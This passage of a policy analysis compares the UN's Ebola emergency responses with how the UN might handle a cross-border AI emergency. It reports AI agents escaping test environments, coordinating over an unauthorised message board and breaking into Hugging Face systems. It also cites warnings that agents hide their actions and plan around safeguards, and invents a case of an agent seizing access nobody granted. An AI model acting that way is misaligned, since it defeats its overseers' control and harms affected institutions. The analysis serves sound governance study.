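| Research and access to vaccines, tests and treatments | 67.7 | 80.2 |

Leadership and coordination had also received more than their estimated budget. The figures are incomplete, since they leave out American aid and Africa CDC reported a much higher total for payments. But if they are roughly right, the response had enough coordinators and lacked paid nurses, beds and community workers.

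This weakens the case for sending a second UNMEER to Congo. Like the first, it could have hired aircraft without waiting for donors and worked across borders as the virus spread. But it would still have faced closed roads, armed groups and frightened families. UNMEER had also spent very little on treating patients. A guaranteed budget for the organisations already providing care would probably have helped more.

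A new mission might still have attracted attention, which Guterres thought was badly lacking when he complained of a "virus of indifference" on 27 August. In 2014 the Security Council had held a meeting on Ebola alone. Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) reported that ambassadors were expected to discuss the outbreak at the Council's 29 September 2026 meeting on Congo, alongside ceasefire monitoring and tensions with Rwanda.

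### The Emergency Platform

While WHO was reforming its own procedures, Guterres proposed an Emergency Platform in *Our Common Agenda*, his September 2021 reform proposals. The platform would be a standard set of procedures for the whole UN to use in any worldwide crisis, not a new body. Once active, it would bring together governments, UN organisations, development banks, companies, charities and experts, and it would have rules for when to stop.

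The first version would have been "triggered automatically" by a large enough crisis of any kind. Later reviewers found that officials in both 2014 and 2019 had tools but hesitated to use them, and an automatic trigger would have addressed that problem. But it is hard to write a single threshold that fits a pandemic, a financial crash and a failure of the internet.

Guterres's policy brief of March 2023 replaced the automatic trigger with his own judgement. Peter Hoffman, who teaches international affairs at The New School in New York, describes the plan in *Complex Global Shocks, Emergency Platforms, and United Nations Reform* (Hoffman, 2024). The Secretary-General would have decided when to activate the platform after consulting the presidents of the General Assembly and the Security Council, the governments and regional organisations concerned, and the relevant international bodies. He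 would have weighed four things:

- how severe the crisis was
- how many people, countries and regions it affected
- how many sectors it cut across
- whether existing arrangements could cope

According to Hoffman, most states liked the idea in principle, but some had reservations or wanted more clarity. Those states mainly worried that a Secretary-General with standing authority to declare a global emergency could act before governments had agreed, interfere in a country's affairs or take over work that belonged to OCHA, WHO or the Council.

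Negotiators took up the plan again for the Pact for the Future, a broad agreement that world leaders adopted on 22 September 2024. "Emergency platforms" appeared in successive drafts that summer. The final text, in Action 54, does not mention them. It met the objections as follows:

| Objection | What Action 54 kept |
|---|---|
| The Secretary-General would gain new powers | He must work "within existing authorities" |
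| He could act without governments | He must consult member states, and responses must respect national ownership and consent |
| The platform would duplicate other bodies | Any new approach must complement them, and OCHA's coordinating role stands |
| It would draw the UN into wars | An armed conflict alone does not count as a complex global shock |

In the Pact, states recognise the Secretary-General's role in bringing states and organisations together in a crisis, and they define a "complex global shock". Beyond this, they ask him only to "consider approaches" to strengthening the UN's response. Hoffman had predicted shortly before the summit that states would agree on some kind of coordination mechanism, but they agreed only to continue discussing one.

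Progress since then has been slow. The UN's tracking page, *Action 54(a)*, records that Guterres's office set up an internal task team by April 2025 and finished a short paper on existing mechanisms and definitions by June. The office planned to consult member states in the last three months of that year. The UN's published accounts of the 2026 Ebola response mention the Standing Committee's scale-up and a coordinator but no emergency platform. Guterres leaves office at the end of 2026, so his successor will decide how hard to push any unfinished work.

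Even the full platform might not have applied to Ebola. The Pact defines a complex global shock as an event that severely disrupts a significant proportion of countries and of the world's population. COVID-19 clearly meets this definition. The West African epidemic, almost entirely confined to three countries, probably does not, and neither does Congo's. If the UN had agreed to the platform in 2013, it could well still have had to improvise UNMEER.

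### Agreed procedures and improvised missions

The table shows how many days the UN took in each large emergency. The count starts on the day the virus was confirmed or the outbreak declared, except for COVID-19, where it starts on the day WHO learned of the first cases.

| Emergency | WHO's alert | UN coordinator or crisis team | UN-wide operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Africa, 2014 | 139 | 143 | 181 (UNMEER) |
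| Eastern Congo, 2018 | 350 | 295 | About 300 (scale-up) |
| COVID-19, 2020 | 30 | 35 | 108 (scale-up) |
| Congo, 2026 | 2 | 43 | At most 55 (scale-up) |

Agreed procedures saved a great deal of time in 2026 because responders did not have to learn new job titles, argue over whether an epidemic counted as a humanitarian emergency or wait for a headquarters to open. In the 2018 outbreak, the same procedures went unused for most of a year. They work quickly only if the people in charge are willing to activate them, and the experience of 2014 and 2018 may have made officials more willing to do so in 2026.

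Improvising delayed UNMEER by about two months, but the mission came with compulsory funding, which procedures alone do not provide. In Congo, the scale-up released staff and set priorities, but officials then had to ask donors for the money.

The two approaches can be combined, because finding staff and agreeing who did what slowed the creation of UNMEER, not the vote. The UN could arrange both before a crisis and ask the Assembly for compulsory funding when one begins. It could also keep more money ready. The UN released up to $60 million within about two weeks of Congo's declaration in 2026, which was more than the Assembly's first grant to UNMEER and came sooner after the outbreak began. By late August, Guterres was warning that the money for the response would last only weeks.

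## Which parts of the Ebola model would work in an AI emergency

The UN could authorise and pay for an emergency mission on artificial intelligence (AI) in much the same way as it did for UNMEER, but it would have more trouble running one. In 2014 it had WHO's medical knowledge, nearby peacekeepers with aircraft, and three governments that wanted help. For AI it has a scientific panel and a forum for discussion. Companies hold most of the expertise and control most of the advanced systems. Many of these companies are based in the United States or China, both of which can veto Security Council resolutions.

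An AI emergency is a serious, fast-moving harm or threat that is caused by AI systems, crosses borders, and is too much for one government or company to handle. The table compares the working parts of the Ebola response with what existed for AI in early December 2026. The last column is a judgement that the UN has not tested.

| Part | Ebola, 2014 | AI, late 2026 | Would it work? |
|---|---|---|---|
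| Warning and evidence | WHO could declare an international alert, but did so late | A UN panel assesses research; nobody has WHO's power to declare an alert | Partly |
| Request from affected states | Three presidents appealed together | Affected states can ask, but the company's home state must also cooperate | Partly |
| Political decision | Secretary-General decided; Assembly endorsed | Same powers, less political agreement | Probably |
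| Technical lead | WHO | No clear equivalent | No |
| Assets to borrow | Aircraft, vehicles, a supply depot | Relief equipment; companies hold the records and specialists | Mainly for recovery |
| Money | Compulsory UN dues, released in stages | Same procedure | Yes |
| Influence over those who must act | UN agencies agreed to cooperate | Companies answer to their home governments | Weakly |
| End condition | Ebola no longer a "grave threat" | None agreed | Only with clearer tests |

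### Warning and evidence

The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in resolution 79/325 of 26 August 2025. According to the United Nations, the panel has 40 experts from every region, who serve in a personal capacity and independently of governments and companies. Fudan University in Shanghai describes the panel's job as turning scattered research into a factual baseline for all countries. The Dialogue lets the 193 member states discuss policy with companies, academics and civil groups. It first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and its next session will be in New York in May 2027, according to a United Nations notice (2026).

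Neither body can declare an emergency or send investigators into a company. The dialogue also meets too rarely to manage a crisis.

Two incidents disclosed in 2026 show how slowly information can reach the people who need it. In one, OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, was testing AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), an analysis by New York University's Center on International Cooperation, reports that the agents had escaped their test environments and coordinated through an unauthorised message board.

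The analysis dates the breach to July, while Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026) places it between May and July. If it spanned those months, it went on for at least a month before anyone stopped it. The UN panel published its assessment on 21 September, 52 days after the end of July and 143 days after the beginning of May. That is quick for a scientific body but far too slow to help contain a breach.

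The other incident became public on 23 September, when Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. The Security Council was discussing the dangers of AI the same day. Governments had no shared system for reporting such incidents, so others that wanted to know whether their own databases were at risk had to rely on the prime minister's announcement.

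Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that at the Council meeting Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist who co-chairs the UN panel, asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked for rapid reporting and for secure channels between governments, technical experts and the operators of critical infrastructure.

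Counting incidents consistently requires a shared definition. Ebola figures were unreliable in early 2014 partly because one country reported only laboratory-confirmed cases. With AI, one company could report an escaped agent as a safety incident while another recorded the same kind of event as a software fault.

Experts also disagree about which danger the Hugging Face breach points to. In a press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI said that basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked. It was more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) reply in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the panel treats a failure of corporate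 oversight as a technical mystery. They also criticise the panel for working opaquely.

Both explanations could be true, since a company can train a badly behaved agent and also fail to contain it. But they suggest different responses. If the main problem was corporate negligence, a regulator should lead the investigation. If the training was at fault, other companies using similar methods need a warning at once. In 2014, UN agencies lost much of the summer arguing over whether Ebola was only a health crisis, and a similar argument could delay a response to AI.

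The UN could more easily detect the effects of an incident than its cause. India's representative suggested at a Council debate in November that AI analysis, satellite images and digital platforms could help the UN anticipate crises, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India Calls for Human Oversight in AI Use During Armed Conflicts* (2026). Such tools might reveal a blackout or a line of ships outside a closed port, but they would not show what an AI agent was doing on a company's servers.

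### Requests for help and the decision to act

A government whose hospitals or ports had stopped working could ask the UN for help, as the three presidents did in August 2014. It might hesitate, because a public appeal would reveal which of its networks were weak. Some West African governments had similar worries about trade and investment.

The UN would also need help from the government of the country where the AI company is based. That government could order the company to preserve records, share them or shut a system down. In 2014 the governments asking for help were the same ones whose consent the UN needed to work on the ground. In an AI emergency, the company's home country might have suffered no damage, and its government might not have asked for help.

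The Secretary-General's powers to organise the Secretariat are not limited to disease, so he could create an AI mission as he did the Ebola mission in 2014, with the Assembly's endorsement and without a Council resolution. Speakers raised AI in 128 of 194 statements in the Assembly's general debate in September 2026, compared with five delegations four years earlier. That interest does not mean that states agree, however, and in the Ebola response no powerful state was defending an industry that many others wanted to regulate.

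The Security Council has discussed AI repeatedly without settling its own role. On 31 December 2025, four of its members, Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece, issued a joint statement committing to keep following the implications of AI for peace and security. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, notes that the statement takes no direct position on how to govern AI, because states disagree about whether the Council should have any part in it.

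On 23 September 2026, France convened the Council's first meeting specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. France argued that AI makes dangerous cyber, biological and chemical knowledge easier to obtain, which would bring it within the Council's remit. The Council's informal expert group on technology, peace and security first met on 18 November, according to Global Issues. The group may help members better understand the subject before a crisis, but it cannot authorise an operation because it is informal.

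The table summarises what the five permanent members said at the September meeting. The French, Chinese and Russian positions come from *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026), and the American position comes from *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026). Both reports cover the British position.

| Government | Position |
|---|---|
| France | States should write common rules within the UN and create a global mechanism for governing AI |
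| Britain | Companies should be transparent, governments should prepare for AI accidents, and the G20 should work towards one set of global standards |
| China | States should cooperate more closely and give equal weight to development and security |
| Russia | Each state should decide its own controls; international talks should be between governments and by consensus |
| United States | Concern about control is no reason to pause development or create a new global governance structure |

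In September 2025, China called for an urgent consensus on governing AI globally, according to its foreign ministry's *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Security Council's High-level Meeting* (2025). Russia has long argued that Council work on AI would duplicate talks elsewhere, according to the Stimson Center's *AI on the Agenda*. Either Russia or the United States could block an AI version of resolution 2177, which would deprive a mission of attention and political weight but would not stop the Secretary-General from creating it.

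American opposition would be a serious problem even without a veto. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". But even if the United States rejected a body that decides which AI systems companies may build, it might accept a temporary mission to restore hospitals and share technical warnings, especially if American systems had caused the damage and other governments were angry.

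The United States has already agreed that AI incidents need some diplomacy. At a summit in Washington, it and China agreed to set up a channel for communicating about them. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical texts from the two governments, though the White House calls AI "Super Intelligence". Before the summit, officials had discussed sharing information on risks and giving early warnings, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, reports that the governments scheduled a dialogue on AI for November.

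The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding between the two countries with the most powerful AI companies, but it gives no role to a third country whose hospitals have lost their records.

Secretary-General António Guterres wants something much broader. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reported that on 24 November he asked the Council for common baselines for the most advanced systems, shared methods of checking risks and an international framework with independent oversight. His deadline is in the title of Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). Even if states meet it, the framework would still be unfinished if an emergency came before late 2027, and Guterres will have left office long before then.

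### A technical lead and known control measures

In 2014, WHO was the recognised source of medical guidance. AI has no equivalent body. The UN panel could explain evidence, but its job is to assess research rather than run an investigation. The ITU, the UN's specialised agency for telecommunications, helps to provide the secretariat for the global dialogue, but its knowledge of networks does not qualify it to explain why an AI agent has disobeyed its instructions.

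National governments have not solved this problem either. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* finds that no American institution is clearly in charge of evaluating AI models or deciding on their release. A June 2026 executive order began to create a classified evaluation process focused on cyber risks, but the process is voluntary and several agencies are competing to lead it. In China, many ministries, security services and technical networks have a stake, but none has clear authority to evaluate the most advanced systems.

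If the UN asked each government for its chief AI investigator during an emergency, it might get several names from each. The Secretary-General could pick one organisation as technical lead, but he would have to do so during the crisis and persuade the others to accept it. UNMEER's partners took four weeks to settle this, even with WHO's role on health already agreed.

Ebola responders also had control measures that had ended earlier outbreaks, and the virus could not plan around them. Responders to a misbehaving AI agent can disconnect computers, cancel passwords and access keys, restore clean copies of software and ask the company to stop the model. These steps should work in many incidents. The panel warns, however, that stopping the Hugging Face breach is "no assurance" that people can reliably control AI agents, and that more capable agents may understand safeguards and plan around them.

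The technical lead would also depend on the kind of harm. If someone used AI to develop a biological weapon, WHO would still be the natural leader of the medical response, and the Ebola model would fit quite well. The AI investigation could run alongside the medical response. If a failure spread through computer networks, the UN would have no obvious agency to lead the technical response.

### Equipment, specialists and money

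An AI mission could borrow aircraft, vehicles and staff from nearby UN missions, as UNMEER did, to deal with the consequences of an incident. If a blackout closed hospitals, for example, the UN could fly in generators and medical supplies. The World Food Programme, which leads the relief system's emergency telecommunications work, could help if ordinary networks failed.

Aircraft would be little help in finding the cause of an AI emergency. Investigators would need the company's records of what its agents had done, access to the model, secure computers to test it on and people who understood it. Companies have most of these. The UN lacked a roster of epidemiologists in 2014, and it would probably struggle even more to hire AI investigators while companies and governments were competing for them.

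In an AI emergency, prior agreements would help more than another supply depot. The Secretariat had standby contracts for aircraft, and it could sign similar ones with security firms, universities and cloud computing companies. Each contract would need to settle confidentiality and legal liability. Otherwise, a company's lawyers could take longer to approve sharing records than UNMEER took to find helicopters.

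The UN would also have to protect its own digital systems, which Ebola did not threaten during UNMEER. The Stimson Center points out that UN peace operations and relief workers increasingly depend on digital communications and logistics, and that an attack could expose the locations of civilians or aid staff. A mission might therefore have to work for a time without its usual email, maps and payment systems.

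Funding would be easier to arrange. The Assembly could again authorize spending before it had a full budget, and the Secretary-General could use his standing authority for small unforeseen costs. In 2014 the Assembly first authorized spending 20 days after it endorsed the mission. The same delay would matter more for an AI mission's investigators than for its recovery work, because the mission would need the investigators immediately.

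The mission would still depend on states paying their share of its budget. If a large contributor opposed the mission and withheld its share, the UN would have to rely on its reserves or donors. The Assembly approved UNMEER's design having barely seen it, and should avoid doing that again. It could fund specialists and relief for the first month and make further funding depend on a plan.

### Influence over companies

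WHO was independent of Ban, but it was part of the UN system and its leaders wanted the mission to work. An AI company has no such connection to the Secretary-General. He can ask the company for help, while the government of the country where it is based can use the law to compel it.

Companies may well want to help, or at least say so in public. Altman told the Council in September that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that people can monitor them and keep them safe. Dario Amodei, head of the leading American AI company Anthropic, proposed international systems for evaluating advanced models and verifying compliance with rules. Ed Miliband, Britain's foreign secretary, replied that the companies themselves were saying governments could not leave it to them to prevent disaster.

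A company facing a real incident would have reasons to be less open. Its records might expose trade secrets or personal data, or become evidence in lawsuits. It might also believe it had fixed the problem. Guterres told the Council in November that accountability must reach the companies that build AI, as it does in aviation and medicine. But he would have no power of his own to compel disclosure during an emergency.

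If a model runs only on the company's own servers, its engineers may be able to stop it within minutes, an advantage no one had in the Ebola response. That advantage disappears if someone has copied the model or the company has released its files for anyone to download. Responders would then have to persuade thousands of network operators to act separately, which would be more like UNMEER's work in the districts, where the mission was weakest.

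### Deciding when the emergency is over

Ban's end condition for UNMEER was vague, but WHO could at least count new patients and monitor their contacts for Ebola's known incubation period. AI agents have no known equivalent. A stolen access key or hidden copy could sit unused for months and then cause another breach, so a week without incidents would be little evidence that the emergency was over.

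A better end condition would require that investigators know how the incident began, operators have closed the access it used, and hospitals and other essential services are working again. Governments would also need to name the organisations that would watch for a recurrence. The mission could then close even if some doubt remained, as UNMEER did while Guinea and Sierra Leone still had cases.

A time limit would also be sensible, perhaps 90 days, with an extension only if the Assembly agreed. This would reassure governments that feared a temporary mission might become a permanent regulator. It would also encourage managers to plan the handover from the start, whereas UNMEER began planning its own only in its fifth month.

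### Hours instead of weeks

Speed is the greatest difference between Ebola and some possible AI emergencies. Reported Ebola cases grew about 48-fold between the end of March 2014, when the total was 112, and 14 September, just before the UN set up its mission. The number of doublings was therefore

log₂(5,335/112) ≈ 5.6

If the number of networks affected by an AI incident doubled every six hours, it would grow 48-fold in about 33 hours. The UN would need to have a mission in place in a day and a half to match the speed of its 2014 response relative to the growth of the problem, and almost every reviewer thought that response was too slow.

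The three days that formal authorisation took in 2014 would no longer look fast either. Ebola cases were then doubling every 26 days, so they grew by about 8 per cent in three days. An AI incident that doubled every six hours would double 12 times in the same period, growing 4,096-fold. Real growth would probably stop sooner, because no vulnerable systems were left or engineers had blocked the spread, but by then the UN would have missed the chance to contain it.

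The six-hour figure is only an assumption, and some AI emergencies could develop over weeks or months. The Hugging Face breach may have been one of these slower emergencies, with one known victim rather than a chain reaction. A UN mission would have a much better chance in a slow emergency, but planners cannot count on an emergency being slow, so somebody else must be able to act in the first few hours.

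### An invented case in four countries

In this hypothetical case, a company based in a country with a Security Council veto sells an AI agent that maintains business software. The agent's task is to keep customers' systems running, which it finds easier with access that nobody has given it. It copies access keys and begins to alter software belonging to the customers' suppliers. Some of the changes are faulty, and they close a port in one country, lock hospital records in another and interrupt card payments in two more.

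The table runs the 2014 sequence on this case, assuming that the UN again moves at the pace it managed after Ban's letters.

| Step in 2014 | What happens in the invented case | Does it stall? |
|---|---|---|
| A laboratory confirms the virus | Four countries see separate faults; only the company's records connect them | Yes, until the company looks and shares what it finds |
| WHO declares an alert | No organisation has the authority to declare one | Yes |
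| Affected presidents appeal | On day 2, two governments ask the UN for help | No, but the other two have not yet realised they are victims |
| Ban announces a mission | The Secretary-General does the same on day 2 | No |
| Security Council adopts a resolution | The company's home state objects to the draft | Yes, though the mission can go ahead |
| Assembly endorses the mission | It votes on day 4 | Probably not |
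| First staff arrive | They arrive on day 12 | Not formally, but the spread is over |
| Organisations divide the work | They have no agreed technical lead | Yes |
| Mission closes | Services work again, but investigators cannot rule out hidden access | Yes, without agreed tests |

The first stall would do the most damage. The port, the hospitals and the banks would each call their own technicians, who might spend hours repairing symptoms. Suppose the company's engineers notice the pattern after 12 hours and stop the agent. The altered software would remain in place, and customers in other countries would not know to check for it. At that point, an agreed duty to warn them could prevent more harm than any later UN vote.

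An AI emergency would also carry the political danger of being mistaken for an attack. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, warns that rival powers could easily mistake an AI-related cyber incident for intentional escalation. Governments knew that nobody had sent Ebola to West Africa deliberately, but in the invented case, the country with the closed port might suspect the company's home government. The home government would then need to send a message quickly, supported by evidence from the company. It could use the American and Chinese channel, but only if those two countries were involved.

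UN staff arriving on day 12 could still help the hospitals with the locked records, find specialists for countries that had too few, and combine the four governments' evidence into a single account. These tasks are close to what UNMEER did best, which was moving ambulances and laboratories to places that were short of them. Their mission would have contributed almost nothing to stopping the agent.

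### Four ways to organise the response

A large advantage of improvising another mission is that the Secretary-General could choose its leaders and location after the facts were known. Nobody can predict what an AI emergency will look like, and a body designed for a cyber incident could be wrong for a wave of fake evidence during a war or for a biological attack. He would also be asking for support when governments were most willing to give it, including those that had refused to create anything in advance. UNMEER shows that an improvised mission can get compulsory funding and a visible leader within weeks.

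It also shows that a new mission spends much of its first two months looking for staff and working out who does what. A mission improvised during an AI emergency would therefore be much better suited to the recovery than to the first hours of the emergency.

Procedures agreed beforehand could reduce that delay without a large institution. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, a proposal from the American think tank IAPS, argues for developing communication channels before a crisis. It suggests that the United States and China agree on definitions, share information routinely, notify each other of incidents and review them afterwards. Before the two governments agreed to a dedicated channel, logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* made a similar case for one. It notes that China's 2025 national emergency plan already lists AI security incidents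 alongside earthquakes and epidemics.

The UN could extend the same idea to other countries. States could name an office that answers calls at any hour, agree on what companies should preserve after an incident and decide in advance who would lead the technical work. This would require less of governments than the Emergency Platform did, since they would not have to give the Secretary-General new powers. Officials may still hesitate to use agreed procedures, as they did in eastern Congo in 2018 and 2019. An AI procedure would therefore need a deadline for deciding whether to activate it, and the person who decides should have to publish the reasons for any refusal.

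Supporters of a standing body can argue that a list of telephone numbers cannot replace people who already know the systems. Permanent staff could test models, practise with companies and earn governments' trust before an emergency. They could also compare incidents that looked unrelated to each victim, which would have been the most useful thing to do in the invented case. Guterres points to aviation and nuclear energy as technologies that earned public trust through accountability. The UN panel recommends learning from industries with incident reporting and independent scrutiny.

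A permanent body would probably give the best protection if governments let it see what companies know. They are unlikely to do so soon, because the United States opposes new global structures, Russia wants controls to remain national, and a treaty could take years. A permanent body could also be slow to raise the alarm, as WHO was in 2014. A small incident unit inside the Secretariat would be easier to create, but it would have to rely on information shared voluntarily until states gave it more authority.

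The alternative is to leave the response to states and companies. They could act in the first hours, when the UN almost certainly could not. Engineers can stop their own systems, home governments can enforce the law, and national cyber teams already know their networks. An outside mission might slow them down with more meetings. Another reason to rely on national law, according to Tucker and colleagues, is that established rules on corporate liability can hold companies responsible for failures of oversight.

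The drawback is that most countries do not have a leading AI company or much influence over one. They would have to trust a foreign company to investigate itself and a foreign government to share the findings. The Stimson Center reports that developing countries told the Council in 2025 that they feared being left behind. It adds that these countries may import digital weaknesses faster than they gain the ability to deal with them. If a harmful AI agent shut down such a country's hospitals, the company might fix its product within a day, but the hospitals could still go weeks without records, money or technical help.
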